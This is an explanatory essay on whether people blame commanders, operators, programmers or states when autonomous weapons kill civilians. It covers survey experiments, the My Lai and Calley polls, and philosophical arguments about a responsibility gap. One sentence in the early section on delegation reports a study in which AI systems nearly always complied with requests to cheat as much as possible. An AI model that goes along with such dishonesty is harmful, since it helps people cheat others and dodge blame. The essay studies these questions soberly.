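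The experiment better supports the claim that people are more lenient towards someone who let a machine fail than towards someone who failed in person. Kneer and Christen cite the stronger conclusion that superiors escape more punishment by delegating to machines than to people. They consider it consistent with their own result that the general who sent the AI got less blame than a human pilot who committed the act. But the experiment is not evidence against their other finding, that the general is worse off with an AI than with Woods, because no one in the puzzle game committed a crime that might have drawn blame away from the person in charge.

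The participants did not use machines to avoid blame. About 56% delegated to the algorithm and 46% to another person, a difference that could be chance, and those who delegated were mostly people who doubted their own answers. A commander with something to hide might delegate to a machine to avoid blame, and he would also find it more obedient than a person. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025) reports that AI systems nearly always complied when asked to cheat as much as possible, whereas people often refused, even though they earned more by complying. A human pilot ordered to bomb prisoners can refuse or testify about the order later.

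### Politicians and designers

In *Political accountability and autonomous weapons* (2015), a survey experiment, James Igoe Walsh tested whether a weapon's autonomy shields political leaders from blame. Respondents still held political and military leaders responsible when the weapon was autonomous, and they also assigned some responsibility to its designers and programmers. This agrees with the studies in which people blame the machine as well as humans, not instead of them.

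Governments can already distance themselves from a killing by hiring private contractors. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* describes an experiment in which either regular troops or a private company carried out a failed operation. Americans and others have long suspected that politicians outsource force partly to avoid blame, but the results suggest that this may backfire. The public regards contractors as inferior and may blame politicians more for using them. An autonomous weapon that people already distrust could have the same effect. The comparison is loose, though, because contractors, unlike weapons, can be sent to prison.

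The accountability statement in the 2022 experiment covers the commander and the operator. People do blame the commander, but findings conflict on whether they blame the operator. The statement does not mention the company that built the drone or the minister who approved it. Some of Walsh's respondents thought the programmers shared the responsibility, and someone with that view would take the statement as a promise to punish only some of those responsible.

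### From a story to a real killing

Kneer and Christen told respondents that the general sent the aircraft to bomb a factory and that the pilot bombed surrendering soldiers instead. People argue about such facts after a real strike. The army might blame a technical fault, the manufacturer might blame misuse, and it could take years to find out who was right. Danaher's fear that someone will deliberately steer the blame concerns this period. Dawtry and Callan left the circumstances of the shooting they described unclear, but they also did not give people competing accounts to choose from.

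The researchers also didn't survey people who live where the strikes happen. Kneer and Christen point out that the three countries they studied are all rich, educated and democratic. A relative of someone killed in a strike may care much less about the difference between Woods and EMEX2 than a paid survey participant in Germany does, and may blame the whole country that sent the aircraft.

Comparisons between versions of a story probably carry over to real cases better than the ratings do. The artificial setting affects all participants, so it can't easily explain why General Smith was judged more harshly in one version than in the other. The finding that EMEX2 scored above the middle of the scale is less certain. The questionnaire asked everyone to rate the AI before the general, and some may have blamed it only because it was on the list. Kneer and Christen reply that other researchers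 have found similar blame for machines when they asked different questions and when people answered in their own words.

None of these studies tested Danaher's warning about trust in the law. To do so, researchers would have to tell people that a court had cleared the general, then ask what they thought of the court. Kneer and Christen see two possible outcomes. Repeated acquittals could reduce people's trust in institutions if their wish to punish is rigid. If it is flexible, they may get used to deaths for which nobody is held responsible, and stop demanding punishment even for a careless commander who deserves it.

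## Does holding someone accountable restore support after civilians have been killed?

In the 2022 experiment, respondents read a promise about a strike that had not happened yet. After a real strike kills civilians, an army can go beyond promises and investigate, put an officer on trial, apologise or pay the families. Most of the evidence on how the public reacts comes from wars in which humans aimed the weapons, so applying it to a machine's mistake takes some guesswork. In the best-documented case, most Americans disapproved of a US lieutenant's conviction for the My Lai massacre.

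To test whether accountability restores support, researchers would have to compare three groups. Suppose 60% of people support a military campaign when they read nothing about civilian deaths, 45% when they read that a strike killed nine villagers, and 50% when they also read that a court convicted the commander. The conviction would have restored five of the fifteen points lost. Researchers have mostly measured either the loss of support or people's opinion of the punishment, so the two kinds of findings have to be combined.

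### How much support civilian deaths cost

*Civilian Casualties and Public Support for Military Action* (Johns and Davies, 2019) reports four experiments on representative samples, two run in both the United States and Britain and two in Britain alone. The experiments varied the death toll in stories about Western military action. Support was lower whenever the toll was higher, and the effect was moderate. The victims' religion and whether the story humanised them made surprisingly little difference.

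Blunter questions can produce larger effects. Johns and Davies cite an experiment by Christopher Gelpi and colleagues in which approval of a military action was 17 points lower when respondents were told it would kill 2,000 civilians. They distrust that figure because people without firm views tend to seize on whatever consideration the question mentions.

Two real events affected support for war very differently. In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the Amiriyah bunker in Baghdad and killed several hundred civilians, many of them children. One poll found that 92% of Americans knew about the bombing, yet support for the war did not drop. In 2004, photographs of American soldiers abusing prisoners at Abu Ghraib led to a significant fall in support for the Iraq War, although the abuse killed far fewer people. One possible reason is that the bombing looked like a mistake, since the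 Americans said the bunker was a command post, while the photographs showed deliberate cruelty. But the Gulf War was also short and going well, while the occupation of Iraq was neither by 2004.

A drone that mistakes villagers for insurgents resembles the bunker more than the prison. If people react as they did in 1991, the deaths may reduce support for the war only slightly, leaving little for a trial to restore. But Walsh (2013) argues in *Precision Weapons, Civilian Casualties, and Support for the Use of Force* that people expect more of precision weapons such as drones and so are less tolerant when those weapons kill civilians. His experiments are consistent with this. A government that advertises an autonomous drone as safer than a pilot would therefore raise the standard by which people judge the drone's first mistake.

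### Judging by law or by success

Researchers disagree about why foreign civilian deaths bother people, and their theories lead to different predictions about punishment. Inkstick's *Do Civilian Deaths Reduce Support for the Pentagon?* sets out the theories that Stephen Roblin examined in his Cornell University dissertation. One is that decades of human rights advocacy have taught Americans to judge wars by international law, so news of unlawful killing erodes their support. If that is right, a prosecution might reassure them by showing that the army enforces the law. Another is that Americans mainly want to win and to get their troops home, and foreign deaths matter to them only if they get in the way of those goals. In that case, they would have no reason to care about a prosecution, and might resent it if it made soldiers hesitate.

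Roblin prefers a third explanation, that people judge killing in war by the same moral instincts they apply to harm anywhere else. He ran six survey experiments, two with nationally representative samples, in which the civilian deaths were accidental, foreseeable or intentional. Support for using force "decreased as intent shifts from accidental to foreseeable to intentional". Military success affected how strongly people reacted, but they still objected to civilian deaths when the strike was effective, which counts against the idea that the public cares only about winning.

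It is harder to separate morality from law. The law also treats deliberate killing of civilians as worst and honest mistakes as least serious, so a public that judged by law would put the three kinds of death in the same order. Dill and Schubiger found a similar overlap among 3,000 Americans, whose preferences about the use of force largely matched what international law demands even though nobody had told them that the law was at stake. The exception was the wish to keep American soldiers alive, which outweighed both legal and moral considerations. Autonomous weapons keep soldiers out of danger, so people may forgive them some civilian deaths for that reason. (In the 2022 experiment both drones protected the troops equally, so it could not show this.)

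If intent matters as much as Roblin thinks, public support depends heavily on how people classify a machine's mistake. Whether the nine deaths look accidental or foreseeable depends on what the commander knew about the weapon's faults. Deaths are harder to classify when an army publishes its drone's error rate, because it knows that some strikes will kill the wrong people but not which ones.

Convicting the commander could also raise support by showing that the army punishes wrongdoing. But it would show that the killing was a crime, when many people may have thought it was an accident, and this could lower support even among those who think the conviction was right.

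### Does obeying the law win approval?

In 2019, the survey company Lucid asked 6,258 people in the United States, Britain and France about a fictional civil war abroad. Respondents read that the government forces and the rebels had each been either "following" or "violating" international laws on how combatants may fight, then rated how each side was fighting. The table gives the average ratings, from 0 (strongly disapprove) to 1 (strongly approve).

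| Country | Government violating the law | Government following the law | Rebels violating the law | Rebels following the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| France | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| Britain | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 0.55 |

Changing a single word moved approval by 0.09 to 0.22. Respondents were less willing to back their principles with military help. Among Americans, support for sending troops to help the rebels rose from about 8.5% to 16% if the rebels obeyed the law, but whether the government obeyed the law made no significant difference to support for giving it military help. A smaller survey of 549 Americans in 2024 tested whether people stop caring about the law when their own country's interests are at stake. Obeying the law had a larger effect when American interests were high, which counts against the theory that the public judges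 only by success.

These results show that people reward armies for a record of lawful fighting. No version of the story included a trial, so the results don't show how support changes when an army breaks the law and then punishes the culprit. People also might not think an army was "violating" the law after one misidentification by a drone, and they would be right not to if it was an honest mistake.

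The respondents were also judging foreigners, and people find it harder to accept accusations against their own troops. In 2013 and 2014, two experiments with 3,000 Americans in total tested reactions to international fact-finding reports about war crimes by US Marines in Afghanistan. The reports did not settle what had happened or lead Americans to condemn the marines. Moral language increased support for prosecuting the offenders and compensating the victims more than legal language did, as Roblin's theory would predict.

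*International law, military effectiveness, and public support for drone strikes* reports an experiment on a nationally representative sample of Americans, in which legal criticism from international organisations and campaign groups could shift attitudes to their country's drone programme. Perhaps people accept criticism of a programme more readily than criticism of a marine. If so, they might readily believe a report that blamed a drone's software, because it would not accuse a person. But such a report would leave those who want a person held accountable with nobody to punish.

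### My Lai and Lieutenant Calley

On 16 March 1968, the American soldiers of Charlie Company landed at My Lai 4, a Vietnamese hamlet where they expected to fight a Viet Cong battalion. They found old men, women and children, and killed hundreds of them. *The My Lai Massacre*, a chapter from *Crimes of Obedience* by the social psychologists Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton, traces the orders down the chain of command. Lieutenant Colonel Frank Barker, who planned the operation, apparently put nothing in writing, but he strongly suggested that the troops should obliterate the area. His staff said the civilians would have left for the market by seven in the morning, and he did not specify what to do with any who stayed. Captain Ernest Medina passed the message on to the company. Some of his men, including Lieutenant William Calley, believed he had ordered them to kill the inhabitants, though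 it is unclear whether he had.

Calley and some of his men shot groups of villagers beside a trail and in a ditch. In March 1971, a court martial convicted him of murdering 22 people and sentenced him to life in prison. The Army charged 14 officers over the massacre and its cover-up, according to *War Criminal or Scapegoat*, an article on Military.com, but only Calley was convicted of the killings.

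The American public reacted more strongly to William Calley's conviction than to the My Lai massacre. *Reactions to the Calley Trial* (1973) says that Americans seemed to take the massacre in stride but responded to the verdict with anger and bitterness. In a December 1969 *Minneapolis Tribune* poll, most people were more disturbed by media coverage of the massacre than by the massacre itself. After the verdict, the governor of Indiana ordered flags on state property to fly at half-mast in protest, TIME reported in *The Clamor over Calley*.

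Digital History, an online archive at the University of Houston, has the results of several polls from April 1971. Gallup telephoned 522 adults for *Newsweek* and found that 11% approved of the verdict against Calley and 77% disapproved. Louis Harris interviewed 1,600 people in person and found that 24% agreed with the verdict and 65% disagreed. Wording may partly explain the gap, since Gallup specified "premeditated murder" while Harris asked only whether people agreed with the guilty verdict. Someone who thought Calley was guilty of a lesser crime could have agreed with the verdict in the Harris poll but disapproved of it in the Gallup poll.

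Gallup also asked the people who disapproved why they did. Of the full sample, 56% said that many others shared the responsibility, 15% said that what happened at My Lai was not a crime, and 1% gave both reasons. In answer to a separate question, 70% said Calley was being made a scapegoat for the actions of people above him. Opponents and supporters of the war could both dislike the verdict. TIME later wrote that many who readily believed the massacre had happened thought accountability was essential but that the whole system should answer for it, while others thought the Army had sent Calley to kill and had no right to punish him for it.

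Many Americans seem to have seen the guilt of Calley's superiors as a reason to let him go, though some of the 56% surely wanted the colonels tried as well. A poll commissioned by President Nixon and taken on 5 and 6 April found that 51% favoured freeing Calley, 28% favoured a much shorter sentence and only 9% favoured upholding it. Even if everyone who saw no crime wanted him freed, about a third of Americans wanted him freed for some other reason. Officials also reduced his punishment. His commanding general cut the sentence to 20 years, the Secretary of the Army cut it to 10, and Calley won parole after a third of that.

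A month after the verdict, Kelman and his colleague Lee Lawrence surveyed 989 Americans about who should be held responsible for such killings. TIME's *Malaise and My Lai* reports that respondents thought, by more than five to three, that the Army should not have tried Calley, and that two-thirds believed most people would shoot the inhabitants of a village if ordered to. People who think most others would have done the same have a reason to excuse Calley.

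Tyler (1990), in *The Social Psychology of Authority*, summarises how Kelman and Hamilton later used the survey to distinguish two ways of thinking about subordinates. Some people hold a soldier responsible because they think individuals answer for the consequences of what they do. Others do not, because they see him as fulfilling the duties of his role, with no personal motive. Tyler objects that the officers at My Lai may have been more ambitious than obedient. They had vague instructions and were encouraged to show initiative, so they could have been guessing what their superiors wanted and trying to excel at it.

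### If a drone had done it

My Lai was a deliberate massacre at close range, so it is a poor model for a sensor error. The defence that Calley had only followed orders also had an obvious weakness, because several of his men refused to shoot, which suggested that an ordinary soldier could tell the orders were wrong. Nobody could make that comparison for a drone operator who launched an approved weapon at an approved area and learned only afterwards whom it had killed.

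The complaint about scapegoats would probably be stronger for that operator than it was for Calley, because the operator shot nobody, did not pick out the victims and may not have been able to stop the weapon. If the public could see Calley as a scapegoat even though he fired into the ditch himself, it would almost certainly see the operator as one. A promise to hold officers further up the chain of command accountable might avoid the complaint, but people who remember My Lai may doubt that it would be kept.

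The Calley case also suggests that commanders might be blamed more when the weapon is autonomous. The machine takes over much of what Calley did, so people who would excuse a subordinate because of his role have no subordinate to sympathise with. They could put all the blame on the officer who sent the weapon. The respondents who judged General Smith more harshly for sending an AI than for sending a human pilot may have been doing something like this. But they had read that the killing was a war crime, and more people might defend an officer whose drone killed civilians by mistake.

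Kelman and Hamilton offer a reason the court convicted Calley of the executions when so many other killings at My Lai went unpunished. His victims were standing still or lying in a ditch, witnesses could see who was shooting them, and the intent was plain. Elsewhere in the hamlet, soldiers fired into huts without knowing who was inside, and platoons became so mixed up that investigators could not establish who had killed whom. Deaths from an autonomous weapon would usually resemble these other killings more than the executions. Punishment like Calley's, which caused so much anger in 1971, might therefore be rare, and the public might more often have to react to no one being convicted.

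The polls also can't show how the public would have reacted if the Army had acquitted Calley, because they recorded opinions of the conviction. An acquittal might have caused anger of its own, and the conviction may have reassured some people about the Army even while they pitied him.

### Apology, payment and outside control

Accountability can take forms other than punishment. Berman's *Americans Believe In Accountability In How We Use Force* reports the results of a nationally representative YouGov survey. Berman wrote it for the Center for Civilians in Conflict and the Stimson Center, which campaign and do research on the protection of civilians. Over three-quarters of Americans agreed that their government should express regret or apologise to civilians it harms unintentionally, and 54% agreed that it should help them or their families with money, medical care or rebuilding. When asked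 which elements of accountability were "very important", 75% chose openness about how the authorities handle a case, 75% chose changes to prevent a recurrence, and 64% chose punishment.

The survey also found that 63% thought accountability important when military operations harm civilians "even when no laws are broken". The accountability statement of 2022 covered only unlawful killings, so it left out other deaths for which most Americans want accountability. After an honest mistake, an army could apologise and pay compensation without claiming that anyone had committed a crime. It could also correct the software in every drone of the same type, which it cannot do with pilots. That might reassure the public, or people might be alarmed that every drone had the same fault.

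These figures probably overstate how much people value accountability. Respondents could agree that a government should apologise without giving anything up, and people tend to agree with statements that interviewers put to them. The survey gave no examples to illustrate the elements of accountability and did not ask anyone to weigh an apology against a successful mission. It shows which responses people approve of, but not whether those responses would change anyone's view of the war or the weapon.

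*The Moral Legitimacy of Drone Strikes* (2022) comes closer to measuring a change in opinion. It reports a March 2021 survey experiment that varied why a country used drones and who constrained it. "Tactical" strikes support troops in a declared war zone, while "strategic" strikes are centrally planned killings of terrorist leaders, often in countries such as Pakistan where no war has been declared. The country either set its own limits to protect civilians or accepted limits from other countries. Respondents considered strikes more legitimate when other countries appeared to have control. For tactical strikes under such control, respondents could even absolve the country of moral blame for civilian deaths.

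Allied governments could easily do the same for autonomous weapons by jointly approving the target profiles and the areas in which a drone may hunt. The results suggest that this might protect support better than a trial afterwards. However, the experiment concerned drones with human pilots, and people may not believe that a committee can constrain a machine that selects its own targets. Approval by several governments also does nothing to lessen the harm when nine villagers are killed, and if the appearance of control is enough to win the public's forgiveness, an army could be forgiven without controlling much.

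### Leaders who take the blame

Miller and Reeves (2021), in *Pass the buck or the buck stops here?*, used survey experiments about invented and real crises to compare political leaders who accepted responsibility with those who pushed it onto somebody else. Elected leaders who accepted the blame kept more public support than those who deflected it, because people thought better of them as leaders, but even they would have been better off without the crisis.

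A defence minister whose drone has killed nine villagers might take this as advice to say "I approved this weapon, and I am responsible". That is reasonable advice for protecting the minister's popularity, since voters who admire candour about a flood have no obvious reason to dislike it about a drone. But the experiments measured support for leaders, and voters could think the minister honest while still considering the weapon as dangerous as before. Taking the blame in a speech is also much easier than being held accountable. If the minister stays in office and nobody investigates, people may admire such a speech at first but lose patience when it is repeated after later deaths.

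It is less clear how well leaders could deflect blame onto a machine. A leader who blames a subordinate can look disloyal or cowardly, whereas nobody expects loyalty to software. But blaming an algorithm invites people to ask who bought it.

Research on private military contractors suggests how people might answer this question. *Can Hierarchy Dodge Bullets?* explains why governments find contractors convenient. At the height of the Iraq war, they made up an estimated half of American personnel there, yet the United States does not count their deaths as official military casualties. But the public thinks less of contractors than of regular troops, so hiring them may bring politicians more blame.

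If people have the same reason for blaming a minister who sends an autonomous drone, the blame could shift as the drone's reputation improves. If they come to believe the drone is more accurate than a pilot, a minister might face more criticism for sending the pilot. But the failed mission in the contractor experiment was to protect an American diplomat, and people who judge that kind of failure by competence may judge the killing of foreign villagers by another standard.

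## Is there really nobody who deserves the blame?

Survey respondents tend to blame the commander when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, but he may not deserve it. According to the responsibility gap argument, nobody deserves blame for some of these deaths. If so, an army that promised to punish someone for every such death would sometimes have to punish the innocent. The best replies to it show that a commander nearly always has something to explain, but they are much less successful at showing that a careful commander deserves blame.

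### The argument in seven steps

The argument has two main sources. Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), wrote about machines that learn, such as lifts, robot pets and planetary rovers. Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons three years later. Put together, their arguments run as follows:

1. A person is morally responsible for a death only if he had enough control over whether it happened.
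2. The programmers of an autonomous weapon do not have enough control over whom it kills.
3. The commander who sends it does not have enough control either.
4. The weapon itself cannot be morally responsible.
5. So when it wrongfully kills someone, nobody is responsible.
6. A just war requires someone whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths in it.
7. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

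Matthias supplied the first three steps and the idea of a gap. He thought it unrealistic to give up learning machines, and wanted moral practice and the law to adapt to them. Steps 6 and 7 are Sparrow's. Step 5 also depends on the unstated assumption that there is nobody else to consider, but the political leader, the procurement office and the army as a whole are possible candidates.

### Control over a machine that learns

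Matthias starts with ordinary machines. The operating manual describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to do that.

A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory does not fit this division. Matthias imagines a Mars rover that stores pictures of the ground it has crossed and uses them to judge the ground ahead. The rover drives into a hole. Its operator on Earth did not steer it there, and the programmer wrote a sound program. The rover relied on what it had learned on Mars. Some machines learn by trial and error while they work, so their makers have to let them make mistakes.

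Most of this does not apply to a weapon that only compares sensor readings with a stored profile, and an army could forbid any learning after the final tests. But people can lose control of a system in other ways. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) describes an automated car that depends on its driver, a manufacturer, two software companies, several public agencies and data from other drivers. If it crashes, each party may have a legitimate excuse, because nobody could have predicted what the combination would do.

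Matthias mentions in a footnote that a manufacturer may know that 97% of its lifts run almost perfectly. He thinks this doesn't help us decide who is responsible, because it does not guarantee that a lift will make no errors. But nobody can guarantee what a human soldier or an artillery shell will do either, and we still blame people who take unreasonable risks with them. Step 1 is false if control means certainty, since people are almost never certain of the results of what they do. It is plausible if control can include knowingly taking a risk, but then programmers and commanders may well have control.

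Some philosophers reject step 1. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, mentions "tracing" theories, on which someone can be responsible for an event he could not control if it resulted from an earlier choice he could control. A drunk driver, for instance, may be unable to avoid a pedestrian but could have avoided getting drunk. This is a fair objection to a strict reading of step 1, but it leads to blame only if the earlier choice was bad, and launching a well-tested drone after proper checks may not be a bad choice.

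### The programmer

Sparrow accepts that a negligent programmer is to blame, but he gives two reasons why a careful one is not. The first is that the manufacturer may have warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army takes on the responsibility by using it anyway. This only moves responsibility to the commander, so there is still someone to blame. His more important reason is that an autonomous machine can make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. He compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

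In *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2018), Robillard argues that the idea behind the comparison is incoherent because it treats the machine as making real decisions without being responsible for them. He attributes those decisions to the people who programmed it.

The best reply to Robillard is Sparrow's own example of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes his own decisions, not just his commander's, but he does not understand them well enough to deserve punishment. So it is possible to decide without being responsible, though this doesn't show that any machine does so. Robillard's claim also doesn't settle who deserves blame, because a programmer may have made a good decision years ago about how closely sensor readings must match a target.

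Königs (2022) raises a different objection in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*. He describes an engineer who sends out a highly autonomous vehicle without trying to anticipate the risks, and it injures bystanders. She could not control or predict what it did, but she is plainly to blame for her negligence. The same goes for anyone who is reckless or malicious. Königs therefore challenges those who believe in a responsibility gap to name conduct that would be blameworthy if an ordinary machine did the damage but is blameless because the machine is autonomous. He thinks nobody has done so.

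Much depends on what one compares the drone with. A gunner who takes proper care is blameless if a stray shell hits a house, and a commander who takes proper care is blameless if a drone kills villagers. In that comparison, autonomy excuses nobody. But suppose that a pilot carelessly mistakes shovels for rifles. The pilot is to blame, even if the commander and the manufacturer did everything right. When a drone makes the same mistake, there may be no careless person at all. Königs compares autonomous machines with ordinary ones, whereas Sparrow is worried about machines that replace soldiers. (Königs has a reason to avoid the comparison with a human, which is that the human's guilt depends on details one has to invent. A careful pilot can also make an honest mistake.)

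### The commander

An officer who decides to fire a weapon usually accepts the risk that it will go astray, and Sparrow thinks this is also true of existing autonomous weapons. But people expect smart weapons to be more reliable than shells, so he thinks their autonomy must amount to more than unpredictability. Orders influence but don't determine what the machines he has in mind do. The more a weapon really chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to punish the officer who sent it.

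In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2015) use his example of child soldiers to argue against him. They accept that nobody is fully responsible for some killings by children, such as the murder of a toddler, James Bulger, by two ten-year-olds in Britain in 1993, which they presume the boys' parents could not have foreseen. But when children in the Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, kill, its leader Joseph Kony is responsible because he armed and led them. Arming a child would be negligent even for a good cause, just as it is negligent to give a learner driver the keys and stay at home.

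This argument works well when the machine is worse at the job than a trained soldier. If the drone makes fewer mistakes than pilots, sending it is not negligent, and the comparison with the learner driver no longer applies.

Himmelreich bases his argument on control rather than negligence. By his definition, a commander controls whether something happens if the commander could give an order such that, in all relevantly similar situations, it would happen if he gave the order and would not happen if he didn't.

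In the simplest case, a commander orders an autonomous weapon to bomb a particular compound at a particular time, and it does. If the weapon is reliable, it bombs the compound whenever he gives the order and never otherwise, so he controls the bombing. In the next case, he orders it to patrol a large region and attack legitimate targets, and he doesn't stay in contact with it. It finds a target and attacks. He doesn't control the attack on that target, because in a similar situation the weapon might choose another target or none, but he does control whether there is a weapon over the region that might attack something. Himmelreich calls this a "probabilistic outcome" and argues that the commander can be responsible for it.

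To show that such limited control is enough, Himmelreich imagines a killer who operates a machine that kills one of two victims at random. The killer doesn't control which of them dies, but nobody would excuse him for that. Himmelreich also imagines the head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers to save an injured climber. Everyone knows that the rescue is risky and that the climber will die without it. The climber and one ranger die. The head of the team wanted the opposite, but he still has to answer for taking the risk, even if he doesn't deserve blame.

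The two examples support different conclusions. The killer controls whether somebody dies, because his machine always kills one of the two, while a commander who sends out a drone controls only whether somebody might die. In that respect the commander is more like the head of the rescue team, who owes people an explanation and perhaps an apology. Himmelreich largely accepts this. By "responsible" he means answerable, and he leaves open when a commander is also blameworthy.

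On this view, the commander is responsible for taking the risk, not for the bombing. Suppose that two officers send identical drones after identical checks, and one drone kills nine villagers while the other kills nobody. Both officers are responsible for the same thing. Himmelreich defines a responsibility gap as a case where a machine does something for which nobody is responsible, although a human who did it would be. Taken literally, this definition implies a gap here, because nobody is responsible for the attack on the nine villagers. Himmelreich's reply to this problem is that we are more certain that the commander must answer for something than about exactly what it is.

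### Harm that nobody could foresee

Responsibility usually requires some foresight as well as control. Himmelreich thinks commanders will normally have that foresight. Armies test their weapons and tell commanders how often they fail, and a commander has to try harder to find out when more is at stake. If tests show that a drone mistakes one shovel in fifty for a rifle, its commander can foresee that it may shoot farm workers.

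But suppose the tests found no such fault, and the drone attacked because the villagers were carrying a new type of irrigation pipe that matched its profile of a rocket launcher. The commander could foresee this only in the sense that a mayor who opens a bridge can foresee that it may fall. Himmelreich says that anyone can foresee that "mistakes might happen". If that is enough, everybody is answerable for whatever comes of anything they start, and calling the commander answerable tells us little about him. Himmelreich asks how improbable an outcome can be and still count, but leaves the question open.

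He also thinks the commander's control is the same whether the machine makes an error or forms an intention to murder, as the aircraft does in Sparrow's story of the surrendering soldiers. That seems right about the commander. But a general who sends a human pilot also risks the pilot murdering prisoners. If that happens, the general has to answer for sending him, and the pilot for the murders. If the general sends a machine instead, he may be just as responsible as before, but there is no pilot to answer for the murders.

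The argument also applies only to commanders who can really choose whether to deploy the weapon. A commander may be under orders to launch, or another officer may be ready to send the drone if he refuses. In the second case, the attack doesn't depend on him, so the definition no longer shows that he controls it. Himmelreich sets this problem aside by assuming that officers at each level control separate things, but real armies don't divide control so neatly.

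### The rest of the chain

If the commander had little choice, the people who limited his choices may be responsible. *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (Schulzke, 2013) argues that the military hierarchy already divides responsibility among people at different levels and restricts what each of them may decide. A soldier chooses when to shoot, within a mission and rules for opening fire that his superiors have chosen. If an autonomous weapon operates within the same system, its creators and the military and civilian leaders in charge of it can share responsibility for what it does.

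Sharing the blame is a good answer when several people were each slightly careless. The developer may have skipped a test, the minister may have ignored a warning, and the commander may have rushed his checks. But if everyone did their job properly, there is no blame to share.

Smith (2022), in *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems*, starts from institutions instead of from what each person deserves. He imagines a drone that enters a room ahead of the soldiers and, in a split second, kills someone it classifies as a fighter. It uses sensor data that its commander cannot easily interpret, and calculates faster than he can follow. Smith thinks it would be unfair to put the whole burden on him. He proposes that institutions should assign responsibility by rules that people would accept if they did not know which position they would hold. (This test, the "veil of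 ignorance", comes from the political philosopher John Rawls.)

Someone who might turn out to be the young lieutenant would reject a system that punishes only lieutenants, but anyone who might have to answer for his choices would reject one that lets him off completely. Smith therefore expects the rules to spread different penalties across the chain of command and beyond it. For example, the manufacturer might have to compensate the victims, while the commander's career suffers and other people face criminal charges.

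That is a sensible way to design penalties, but fair rules can still penalise someone who did nothing wrong. This seems acceptable when a company has to pay compensation, and perhaps when an officer misses a promotion. It is much harder to accept when someone goes to prison. Smith doesn't settle who should face criminal charges.

### Why an inability to suffer is said to rule out punishment

Sparrow ties moral responsibility to punishment. If someone deserves blame, it must at least make sense to punish him, and on the most plausible theories punishment has to make the offender suffer, either because he deserves to suffer for what he did or because punishment deters only if people fear it.

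An army could lock a robot up, damage it or destroy it. Sparrow thinks this might satisfy our wish for revenge without being punishment. He imagines a grieving relative asking whether the robot has suffered enough. Saying that its gears need oil or that it has been kept from playing chess online would not be an adequate answer. For this to be punishment, the robot's suffering would have to be able to move us to sympathy. If we later learned that another machine had dropped the bomb, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged this one.

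Sparrow says that a machine could have far more tactical knowledge than any human and still fail this test. If a machine did pass, we would have to care about its death as we do about a soldier's, so there would be no point in sending it to war in a soldier's place.

He concedes in a note that punishment meant to reform offenders may not require suffering. On that theory, retraining a drone to stop confusing shovels with rifles might look like punishment. But retraining a drone is much closer to repairing a brake, which requires no finding of guilt, than to reforming a criminal. Someone might also object that a machine could be answerable without being punishable if it could give reasons for what it did. The families would then have an explanation, but the machine giving it could not feel sorry.

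### Armies and states

Taylor (2021), in *Who Is Responsible for Killer Robots?*, argues that a group can be responsible when no individual is. An army has its own procedures for gathering information, setting aims and correcting mistakes, and these outlast its members. It can therefore fail even when no member does. Suppose that the developer properly tested a drone for use in open country, and the procurement office bought it for that purpose. Years later, a headquarters that didn't know about the limit assigned it to villages. If everyone followed the army's rules, the fault lies in the rules, which made no provision for telling the headquarters about the limit. The case for blaming the state is similar, since the state sets up the army and can pay the victims.

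An army cannot suffer any more than a drone can, so if Sparrow's test excuses the drone, it seems to excuse the army too. The solution is probably to replace the test with a requirement that a responsible party be able to understand a complaint, reply to it and change its ways. An army can do these things through its members, but today's drones can't, so step 4 still holds for them, though a machine that could would be a harder case.

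The bigger worry about blaming the institution is that no individual is held accountable. Taxpayers pay the compensation, and the officers keep their posts. People who expect the institution to take the blame may also be less careful. The philosopher Seumas Miller avoids this problem by treating collective responsibility as joint responsibility, which individuals share with the others who contributed to the result, so nobody can escape blame by pointing to the army. But this still leaves the question of whether each individual knew enough, and had enough influence, to deserve a share.

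### Does somebody have to be to blame?

Even if nobody deserves blame for some deaths, we need step 6 to conclude that the weapons are wrong. Sparrow defends this step by appealing to respect. He thinks that if nobody accepts responsibility for killing our enemies, we treat them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who is responsible and why. He also argues on practical grounds that courts cannot prosecute war crimes if they cannot identify who is responsible, and that armies would then fight worse wars.

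Simpson and Müller reply that we already live with deaths that are nobody's fault. Engineers build bridges to withstand some conditions and not others. If a once-in-300-years flood destroys a properly built bridge, the deaths may be tragic without anyone being to blame. The same could be true of a weapon that attacks, say, one civilian for every 100 combatants, as long as it is as reliable as morality requires. Regulators, engineers and commanders would be to blame if they let it fall below that standard or used it outside its limits.

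The obvious objection is that the villagers, unlike drivers who choose to use a bridge, did not agree to this risk. Simpson and Müller answer by comparing policies. In their example, twenty million people each have a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die if nobody acts.

| Policy | Risk afterwards | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce everyone's risk equally | 1 in 1 million for all 20 million | 20 |
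| Protect most people at the expense of a minority | 1 in 19 million for 19 million people, 1 in 100,000 for 1 million | 11 |
| Remove the risk for half and reduce it for the rest | None for 10 million people, 1 in 1 million for 10 million | 10 |

The second policy saves more lives than the first but is unfair, because it makes the risk to the minority five times as high as before. The third is unequal, but it makes nobody worse off. Simpson and Müller think autonomous weapons can be like the third policy, because the army's own soldiers escape the risk and enemy civilians face less of it than they would from an all-human force. Simpson and Müller require the risk to those civilians to be both lower than with human soldiers and as low as the technology allows.

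The first condition is stricter than it looks because it concerns the risk from all the force's operations, not the accuracy of one strike. If a drone halves the risk per strike but the army launches three times as many strikes, the villagers' risk rises by half. Simpson and Müller acknowledge that these weapons might make wars more likely, and say they have not shown the weapons to be permissible all things considered.

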